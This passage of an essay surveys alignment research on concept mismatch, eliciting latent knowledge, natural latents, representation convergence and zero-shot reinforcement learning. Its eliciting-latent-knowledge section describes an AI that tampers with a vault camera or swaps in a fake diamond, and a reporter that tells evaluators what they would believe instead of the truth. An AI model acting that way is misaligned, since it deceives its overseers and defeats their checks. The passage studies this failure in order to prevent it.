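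Wentworth mainly has in mind a different mismatch of concepts, which Demski illustrates with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on, but many psychologists believe it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might model all the symptoms and their links but have no variable for depression, while the people it serves want depression gone but can't hold that detailed picture in their heads. The AI's knowledge should make it a better helper than they are. But it has to avoid the goal "convince people that depression is cured", and it gains nothing by using their cruder model.

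Wentworth looks for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. Demski would rather start from the beliefs of the people being helped. They should believe that the AI's estimate of depression correlates with the true level of depression. If the target were a correlation with their own estimate, the AI could meet it by fooling them. Most of us would similarly trust a leading psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed someone is over our own, without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. But the proposal depends on people being good at recognizing whose judgments are accurate, which would be hard with an AI under pressure to look like a good psychiatrist.

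In a more serious ghost example, Demski describes a society where people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the wishes of their ancestors' ghosts. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts could keep the moral code and drop the explanation, drop everything the ghosts had justified, or try to work out what they would have valued without believing in ghosts. An AI might correctly predict their choice, but they might not trust their own reaction and want to think it over first. As with carbon-14 and the diamond maximizer, the facts don't determine which values to choose.

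If an AI does represent depression exactly as a psychiatrist does, its designers could in principle make that representation the input to its goal, but they would still need a way to single it out among billions of numbers. They could describe depression in words, reward the AI for examples of curing it, or search the network for the neurons that track it. Any of these methods could pick out something related instead, such as patients saying that they feel better.

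### Getting an AI to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies a case where the AI already has the relevant knowledge. An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor uses recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out actions predicted to produce one of those videos.

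Some sequences of actions look good because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict the resulting videos correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it also answers honestly in cases they can't judge.

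They describe two reporters this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, a person's model might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator checks the points until it finds the diamond, then reports which human category that location falls under. The *human simulator* takes only the videos and the actions and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

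| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits on its pedestal | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber carries it off in view of the camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters give the same answers on all the training data, so their training loss is the same and gives no reason to prefer the translator. If the people labelling the data ever make a mistake, the simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistake.

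Christiano and colleagues look for a fix by playing both sides of a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it fails. The builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. These labels rule out a reporter that imitates the onlookers. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible within human concepts would also get them all right. It would fail only later, when the AI used some fact about transistors that no human model contains.

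The builder might then propose that people use AI assistants to expand their concepts. But training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any science that people can follow, so the predictor could still know more than they do. In a more speculative version, people would adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. The breaker replies that such a model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people using it could then label only the video itself. In that case, people would undergo the same ontology shift as the diamond maximizer.

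If the data can't separate the reporters, training could penalize features of the human simulator. One option is to penalize complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator is more like a dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, in which case the simulator is simpler once the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues find it more promising to penalize computing time, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. This would require training questions hard enough that simulating a person takes a lot of computation, and they leave open whether anyone can construct such a dataset.

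They were optimistic in 2021 that a year's work would bring either significant progress or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The problem is still unsolved in 2026, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about the two reporters into theorems. In the paper, an honest answer gives the value that the agent considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, every optimal agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, selecting agents only by their performance may still produce one that imitates the evaluator. In one example, an engineer correctly labels code as sound or faulty during training, and the trained model is then given faulty code that would fool the engineer.

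The second theorem shows that imitation is possible, but not how likely it is. It also covers only training that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal workings. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same set of variables, which makes their problem easier than the one in the vault. They acknowledge that without this assumption, even defining an honest answer may be hard, since a question could refer to something that isn't in the agent's model.

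Experimental work has moved to language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, with the quality given as an input, and then asking the deployed model for behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. It cites earlier evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that directions in their internal activity correlate with whether a statement is true. But an ideal evaluator never appears in training, so the model could instead produce behaviour that suits a slightly sharper human. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored models to test ways of drawing out what a model withholds. Scoring these tests requires knowing the withheld facts, so they don't cover knowledge that humans have no description for.

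### When translation is guaranteed

A direct translator can exist only if the human concept is some function of the AI's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when an agent can be certain of this without knowing anything about how the other agent thinks. Their agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Two conditions on a latent variable Λ matter:

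- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, seeing X₁ adds nothing to their prediction of X₂.
- *Redundancy*: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close, since it can be measured from any sizeable region, and distant regions are almost unrelated once the temperature is known. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice's is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his may be, if and only if hers is natural.

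Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of ten. Alice's latent is the kind of coin. Given the kind, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Either batch alone is enough to identify the kind correctly about 999 times in 1,000, so redundancy nearly holds.

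Bob's latent also has to make the batches independent, so it must contain everything they have in common, even though Bob may think about coins in a way Alice can't imagine. Each batch reveals the kind of coin, so Bob's latent must contain that too, and Alice's concept can be computed from his. The theorem also allows for small errors. Before any flips there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the kind, and seeing one batch reduces it to about 0.0027 bits on average. Knowing Bob's latent instead leaves at most twice that.

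If Alice's concept also includes the year the coin was minted, it still mediates, but the year can't be inferred from the flips. Bob could use the record of the first ten flips as his latent, which is an odd choice but satisfies mediation. Nobody can work out the year from that record, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Wentworth and Lorell's own calculation uses a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often (the winner), then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's winner, mostly because of coins that are almost fair, so the coin's bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits. The winner is not a natural latent, though, because coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both favour heads but behave differently.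 For many rolls of one die, they expect the die's bias to be approximately natural, but they argue this informally and give no figure.

Natural latents don't always exist, and the things people care about most may not be among them. Wentworth stresses in an earlier essay that human values depend on hidden differences between things that look the same, such as whether a smile is sincere. If only one small part of the world carries information about what a stranger feels, that feeling fails the redundancy condition and has no guaranteed translation. The agents must also agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and a network that relies on rough shortcuts may have no latents that mediate. Even if all these conditions hold, the theorem establishes only that a translating function exists. Someone would still have to find that function, which could be as long as the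 dictionary that made the complexity penalty fail.

Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that different minds will use natural latents, but they did not prove this either. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which should suit a system with limited capacity for passing on information. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, which should suit a system that must cope with losing any one input. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. If it is true, an AI's model is likely to already contain a close match for a human concept, which should make the concept much easier to point to.

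### Do networks end up with the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that AI systems converge. Huh and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Huh and colleagues suggested that this happens because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and because larger networks are more likely to be able to form the best one.

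Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the other images a vision model placed nearest to it and the other captions a language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Scores were higher for better language models. But they noted that different senses carry different information, as touch conveys shape but not colour, and that this may limit how far representations can converge.

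Part of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can score higher by chance. Some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions even for unrelated data, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images, then finding the score τ that the shuffled data rarely exceeded. A real score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. With τ = 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

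They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear centered kernel alignment, which compares all the similarities between items at once, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to which, but that there is little evidence that they converge on the overall layout.

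A larger test weakened even the evidence from neighbours. The original comparison used 1,024 image–caption pairs, so an image's ten nearest neighbours could be quite unlike it because nothing closer was available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the share of neighbours that the vision and language models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With that many candidates, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption to one about the same make of car. When the number of neighbours was instead kept at 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

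Koepke and colleagues also ran the original test on 55 language models. Recent models did not continue the upward trend when ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, but the trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. On a set of labelled photographs, longer captions stopped improving agreement between vision and language models at 100 to 250 words. On a measure of the full ordering of similarities, that agreement reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models.

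Researchers still disagree about what the remaining similarity consists of. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons confused the distinction between local and global structure with the distinction between relations and distances. The team linked all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects everything, and counted the links that two models share. After Gröger and colleagues' correction, more capable models still shared more links. This trend flattened as the team required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

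Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test, since about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour. They also question the correction, which turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and similarity into −0.85 in one family of language models. They could predict this drop from each model's features separately. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair, the trend kept its direction after the correction, so they consider global convergence an open question. They attribute at least part of the collapse in the larger collection to its stricter test, because ten neighbours out of millions lie much closer than ten out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test is stricter. But networks can pass it, since pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept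 scores of 0.35 to 0.62 on the same enlarged collections.

Agreement on broad categories may be enough to solve the pointers problem for a goal like "keep the diamond in the vault", if someone can locate the category in the network. It helps much less with goals that depend on fine distinctions, such as whether a smile is sincere. The networks in these studies also learned from photographs people chose to take and text people wrote. Their similarity could come from the structure of the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, or from human ways of categorizing it, which they all absorbed. A system that learned mainly from reward would have less human material to learn from, and the chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, developed some concepts that human experts lacked.

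## How much is lost when a goal cannot be written in the learned features?

Research on *zero-shot reinforcement learning* provides a general way to measure how badly an agent with the wrong concepts may serve its designers, which the examples so far do not. The agent first learns about its environment from recorded experience that contains no rewards. Somebody then gives it a reward function, and it has to produce a good policy immediately, without further training or planning. Its features can no longer change by then, so researchers can compare the reward it gets with the most that any policy could get.

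Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that optimizing for any goal would be easy if practicality didn't matter. The designers could list every possible reward function to some level of precision, and the agent could learn the best policy for each. A practical agent instead compresses each reward function into a short code, often 50 or 100 numbers. It chooses its policy from the code alone, so anything about the goal that the code leaves out cannot affect what the agent does.

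### Successor features

Let φ(s) be the list of feature values that the agent computes for state s. The agent's *successor features* under a policy π are the total amounts of each feature that it expects to encounter:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …].

Here the agent takes action *a* in state s and then follows π through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If a feature is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, its successor feature is the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in the kitchen.

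If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = wᵀφ(s), then the expected total reward is wᵀψ(s, a). An agent that learned ψ before the reward was specified can therefore evaluate a policy by multiplying each successor feature by its weight and adding the results. With *universal* successor features, the agent also learns in advance which policy is best for each set of weights.

When given a new reward r, the agent uses ordinary linear regression to find the weights w that minimize the average of (r(s) − wᵀφ(s))² over the states in its data. It then follows the policy it has learned for the fitted reward wᵀφ. The *span of the features* is the set of all their weighted sums. If the reward lies in the span, the fit is exact, and a 2018 theorem that Touati and colleagues restate guarantees that the policy is optimal, provided the agent has learned ψ perfectly. The theorem does not guarantee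 this for rewards outside the span.

### An agent in four rooms

Suppose an agent can enter any one of four rooms, A, B, C or D, and stay there. It has one feature for "A or B" and another for "C or D", and its data contain the same number of visits to each room. After training, its owner announces the rewards.

| Room | "A or B" | "C or D" | Reward per step | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
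| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The regression gives each feature the average reward of the rooms it covers, so the weights are 0 and 0.1. The agent goes to C or D and earns 0.1 per step, although room A would have given 1 per step. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of x at every step is worth x(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10x. The agent gets 1 out of a possible 10, a loss of 9.

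There is a general limit on this loss. Let ε be the largest gap between the true and the fitted reward in any state, which is 1 in this example. For any given policy, replacing one reward with the other changes the total by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The truly best policy can therefore look worse than it is by up to ε/(1 − γ), and the policy the agent picks can look better than it is by the same amount. Adding the two gives

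loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

For the four rooms, the limit is 2 × 1/0.1 = 20. The agent loses less than half of that, but a small change to the example can make it lose all 20. If C and D gave a reward of −0.1, the fitted rewards would be 0 for A and B and −0.1 for C and D, so the agent would choose A or B. It would have no reason to prefer A, and if it settled in B it would get −10 instead of 10.

When a reward lies outside the span, what the agent pursues and how much is lost also depend on how often each state appears in the data. If the agent had visited A three times as often as B, the first weight would be (3 × 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the agent would again choose blindly between A and B. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) notes that the weights for a reward inside the span don't depend on these frequencies.

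Giving each room its own feature removes the loss, because four features can reproduce any reward on four rooms. A designer who knows the goal in advance needs only one feature. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) notes that any single reward function can serve as its own feature, with a weight of 1. The difficulty is with goals set after the agent has learned its features.

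### When the features identify every state

The features in the last example merge A and B, so the goal fails the test for whether a system can express it. But as with the red boxes on the left and blue boxes on the right, a weighted sum can also fail to represent a goal that passes the test. For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and its features are the cell number x and a constant 1. These features tell the agent exactly where it is. The reward is 1 for every step it spends in cell 3. The best-fitting weighted sum is 0.1x, which is highest in cell 4, so the agent walks past cell 3 to cell 4, where it earns nothing.

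Touati and colleagues saw a similar failure in a simulated maze. Agents that got their features from autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress a state and reconstruct it, didn't learn to reach goals. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a pair of coordinates already describes a position well, so the autoencoder had nothing to improve. A weighted sum of two coordinates keeps rising in one direction, so it cannot single out a spot in the middle.

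With better features, an agent can reach goals that lie well outside the span. For example, an agent might move among 12 positions on a ring, like the hours on a clock, with the cosine and sine of each position's angle as its features. If the owner rewards the agent for being at 3 o'clock, the best-fitting weighted sum of the features is cos(θ)/6, where θ is the angle between the agent and 3 o'clock. It fits poorly, with a value of 0.17 at the goal instead of 1, but it is highest at the goal and falls steadily on both sides, so the agent still takes the shortest route to 3 o'clock. At a discount of 0.9, the general limit allows a loss of 16.7, but the actual loss is zero. Touati and colleagues point out that two such features are enough to reach any position on a ring of any size.

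Ollivier proves that an agent that knows only the code of a reward function should act optimally for the average of all the reward functions that share that code, weighted by how likely each one is. If the rewards in different states are independent random numbers, this average equals the fitted reward, so no other way of using the code would get more reward on average than optimizing it. In the first version of the four rooms, the agent can tell from the code that the rewards in A and B average 0, but not which is higher, so C or D is the best available choice.

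The agent can do better under other assumptions. Suppose the corridor agent knows that its goal is always to be in a single cell, but not which one. Goal cell g produces a fitted slope of (g − 2)/10, so if the slope is 0.1, the goal must be cell 3. An agent trained on goals of this kind could go straight there using the same two features. It would infer the goal from the weights instead of treating the weights as the goal, as the first agent did. Ollivier also derives methods for training the features directly for good average performance, under several assumptions about which rewards are likely.

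### Forward-backward representations

*Forward-backward representations* seem to escape the limit, because they don't start from a list of features. Let M(s, a, s′) be the discounted number of times the agent will visit state s′ if it starts with action *a* in state s and then follows its policy. The expected total reward is the sum of M(s, a, s′)r(s′) over all states s′, for any reward whatever. The table M is far too large to store, so the method approximates each entry as a product,

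M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(s′).

F and B are lists of d numbers that two networks compute, ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is in the data, and z is the code that selects the policy. For a new reward, the agent sets z to the average of r(s′)B(s′) over its data and follows the policy z selects. If the product reproduces M exactly, the policy is optimal for every reward function.

However, the agent still receives only d numbers about the reward, so if there are more than d states, some different reward functions must produce the same code. In the four rooms, suppose the features in B are "room A or B" and "room C or D". Rewards of (1, −1, 0.1, 0.1) and (−1, 1, 0.1, 0.1) then both give the code (0, 0.05). The agent will follow the same policy for both, although one owner wants it in room A and the other in room B.

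The product therefore cannot be exact in general. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that exactness in a finite environment requires d to be at least the number of state–action pairs. In a continuous environment, d would have to be infinite, so no neural network could represent F and B exactly. They also proved that with any smaller d, the agent's estimate of the best achievable total is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. The reward the agent can actually lose is still limited if rewards stay within a fixed range, because no policy can earn more than the highest reward at every step.

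Touati and colleagues conclude that when d is finite, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards in the span of B. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes computing the code as a linear regression of the reward onto that span. The practical advantage over successor features is that one training objective produces both F and B, so designers don't have to choose the features separately and can make d as large as their resources allow.

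Designers can also choose what B gets as input. In an earlier experiment that Touati and colleagues describe, F received camera pixels but B received only the agent's position. In principle, this covers every reward that depends only on position, however complicated. But B gives the same output for any two states with the same position, so no increase in d would let the agent pursue a goal that depends on anything else in the picture.

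### How much agents lose in tests

Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of these methods, testing forward-backward representations and ten ways of learning features for successor features. The 13 tasks included reaching points in a maze and making a simulated cheetah run backwards. The agents first learned from stored data. For most tasks, they then received 10,000 states labelled with rewards, and in the maze they received the goal. For comparison, TD3, a standard algorithm, learned each task separately from the same data with the rewards included.

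Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's performance on average, and 85% on one of the three datasets. The next best method reached 74%, using features that change slowly along the paths in the data, as the cosine and sine do on a ring. The other methods did well on some tasks and badly on others. Even random features worked on the four-legged robot.

A loss of about a fifth is small for an agent trained without rewards. But people chose these tasks because they are natural goals for a walking robot or a maze runner, and such goals may be unusually easy to express in features that describe movement. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the agents would do on an arbitrary reward function. All the environments were also deterministic.

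Di Ventura and colleagues separated the sources of loss. For universal successor features, they proved that

loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) max|r − wᵀφ| + ‖w‖ × (error in the learned ψ).

The first term is the limit from the four-room example. The second covers mistakes in learning the successor features, which the example assumed were absent. The paper then computes both kinds of error in a grid world with 104 cells, using features that each mark a block of cells. With nine features, each block is four cells by four, and with 104, every cell has its own feature.

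As the blocks got smaller, the error from fitting the reward fell to zero. But the error in the learned successor features grew, because the agent had to learn good behaviour for a much larger space of possible rewards. The total error stayed at a similar level. Only an agent that learns perfectly could therefore give every room its own feature without adding to its learning error.

Forward-backward representations have no separate error for fitting the reward. Their largest error in the grid world came from the inexact product of the forward and backward representations, and it shrank as the representation dimension d grew. Di Ventura and colleagues consider this error conceptually distinct from a poor fit to the reward, but closely related to it.

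Zheng and colleagues also found that training may never converge, because F and the policies depend on each other. Their simpler version learns only where the policy that collected the data tends to go, then improves on that policy by a single step for any given reward. It performed 24% better on average across ten simulated environments. Di Ventura and colleagues note that one step of improvement doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, so these gains come from more reliable learning and don't remove the limit on which rewards can be expressed.

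### Extensions in 2026

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) deals with environments whose rules change as well as their rewards, such as a floor that becomes more slippery. The method still requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features, and it writes the probabilities of what happens next as a weighted sum of a second set of features. The paper's limit on the loss contains extra terms that grow with the difference between the old and new rules and are zero when the rules are the same. In grid worlds with unfamiliar combinations of rules and rewards, the agent's policy accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features.

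Another extension covers goals that are not sums of rewards. An owner might want an agent to visit every room equally often, and no reward for being in a particular room expresses that. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with one state and two actions, where the goal is to use both actions equally often. The agent has to choose at random, but standard forward-backward training may produce only policies that always take the same action.

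Bagatella and colleagues add a bonus for randomness during training. When given a goal, the agent tries many codes, predicts how often each resulting policy would visit each state, and picks the code that best serves the goal. In a simple test environment, the score for exploring evenly rose from 0.37 to 0.90, while the score on ordinary rewards stayed at 0.99. The score on goals with constraints rose from 0 to 0.65 but varied widely between the three training runs.

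Some code provably comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for any smooth goal about how often the agent visits each state. The proof assumes exact training, and the full guarantee requires infinitely long codes. The method extends only the form a goal can take, not the distinctions the agent can make, so an agent that merges A and B still cannot divide its time equally between them.

### Planning with a world model

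*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists planning with a world model as a separate way to handle new rewards, although Touati and colleagues' stricter definition of "zero-shot" excludes planning. A planning agent uses its world model to predict the states each plan would lead to, applies the reward function to those states, and picks the plan with the highest total. The reward function can be any rule the agent can compute from a predicted state, not just a weighted sum.

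This makes a difference in the corridor, where a planner can apply the rule "1 if x = 3, otherwise 0" directly:

| What the agent represents | Goal | Agent with successor features | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B" and "C or D" | Be in A and avoid B | Goes to C or D | Cannot tell A from B either |
| Cell number | Be in cell 3 | Goes to cell 4 | Goes to cell 3 |
| Cosine and sine on a ring | Be at 3 o'clock | Goes to 3 o'clock | Goes to 3 o'clock |

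A planner can use any goal that passes the test for expressibility, as long as its model predicts the relevant states correctly. An agent with successor features is certain to succeed only if the goal is also in the span of the learned features.

This flexibility requires computation each time the planner gets a new goal. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a trillion 20-step plans, so practical planners search only some of them or use shortcuts. A planner may therefore fail to achieve a goal that it can express.

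### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent competent at enough long goals must have learned a world model. This applies even to agents with no explicit world model or explicit planning, which engineers often train.

The analysis assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. Every state must be reachable from every other, the rules must stay the same over time, and there must be at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

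Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that works out an estimate P̂ purely from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The procedure is to give the agent either-or goals and observe which option it pursues. For example, suppose pushing a sticky door opens it with an unknown probability. The goal might be either to press a red button and then have the door open in at most k of 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open in more than k. A competent agent presses blue when k is small and red when k is large. If it switches at about k = 30, it is behaving as if the probability is about 0.3, and because it is competent, the true probability must be close to that.

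For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 51 must have a model that gives that probability to within 0.11. With n = 1,001, the error can be at most 0.024, or 0.032 if the agent succeeds only half as often as it could. Long goals therefore require even an agent that often fails to have an accurate model.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can't learn anything about the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result, and many different sets of probabilities lead to the same choice.

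They also tested the procedure on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

People often cite the *good regulator theorem* of 1970 to claim that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that a certain kind of controller must respond to each state in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state would meet this requirement without predicting anything.

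The proof requires competence at only a small set of about n goals. An agent that has mastered those goals must have enough information to plan for any other goal about the same states. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent can use this information for a new goal. The information is implicit in the agent's choices, and nothing guarantees that the agent consults it, or that anyone can give the agent a goal it wasn't built to accept.

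The model may also omit rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. A goal that depends on such an event, such as preventing a one-in-a-thousand accident, may need knowledge the agent never had to acquire.

The theorem also takes the list of states as given. If box colours and positions change in ways that don't depend on weight, an agent could be competent at every goal about colour and position without learning anything about weight. The theorem's agent also observes everything on the list, so it is unclear, according to Richens and colleagues, what an equally flexible agent would have to learn about latent variables.

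## Can a system optimize for something it has no concept of?

Living things got better at reproducing for some three billion years before any of them had a nervous system. When bacteria are exposed to an antibiotic, a few may carry a mutation that lets them survive it. They leave more descendants, which inherit the mutation, and after enough generations most of the population is resistant. No bacterium needs a concept of antibiotics or of descendants for this to happen, because the environment determines which bacteria survive and reproduce.

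A process can therefore improve something it does not represent internally. The warehouse robot did this when it carried boxes to a scale one at a time and kept those that raised the reading. A system that lacks a concept can also be given a goal by description, such as "whatever the assay laboratory certifies as diamond", and rely on the laboratory to know what diamond is.

### Search against an outside score

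*Black-box search* tries candidates and keeps the ones that score well, without using any other information about the goal. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system of the same name that searches in roughly this way for better computer programs. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which runs any program and returns a score. The system then repeats five steps:

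1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few others that did well.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes a change to the chosen program.
4. The system makes the change, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It adds the new program and its score to the database.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. One was to mark as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid without any three of them forming an isosceles triangle. In their usual setup, each program in the database is a search method that has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best set of points so far. The program's score is the score of the best set it finds. The previous record was 110 points, and after a few days AlphaEvolve found a set of 112.

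Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years.

AlphaEvolve has more to guide it than natural selection does. Its language model has a concept of a triangle, and Georgiev and colleagues had told it that the best sets of points were probably almost symmetrical and concentrated near the edges. But a program can score well even if the model has no concept of why it works. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one bare square in every row and column. Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids where n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve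 found the best solution for all of these, which for a 36 × 36 grid takes 45 tiles instead of the obvious 70. In some runs, it had found a method that worked but had not identified the principle behind it. A program from one of these experiments gave inconsistent results on grids of other sizes.

AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't change during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) instead trained a model on a single problem while the model was trying to solve it. At each of 50 steps, the system picks eight earlier solutions and has the model write 64 new attempts starting from each. It scores all 512 and adjusts the model's weights to make the best attempts more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average score, but here the highest-scoring attempts count for much more, because the researchers need only one excellent solution.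 A run costs about $500. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) kept the same search procedure but had the model write notes on what had worked instead of changing its weights.

Both teams tried a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. It asks for a way to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. Researchers try to lower the best known upper bound on how often the commonest difference must occur, as a fraction of n:

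| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| 25,600 independent attempts by a fixed model | 0.380906 |
| The same model, trained on the problem (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | 0.380876 |
| The same model, fixed but with notes (Liu and colleagues) | 0.380862 |

### What an uninformative score costs

Suppose somebody has to find a secret string of 20 bits, out of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strings. If the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess rules out only one string, and the search takes about 524,000 tries on average.

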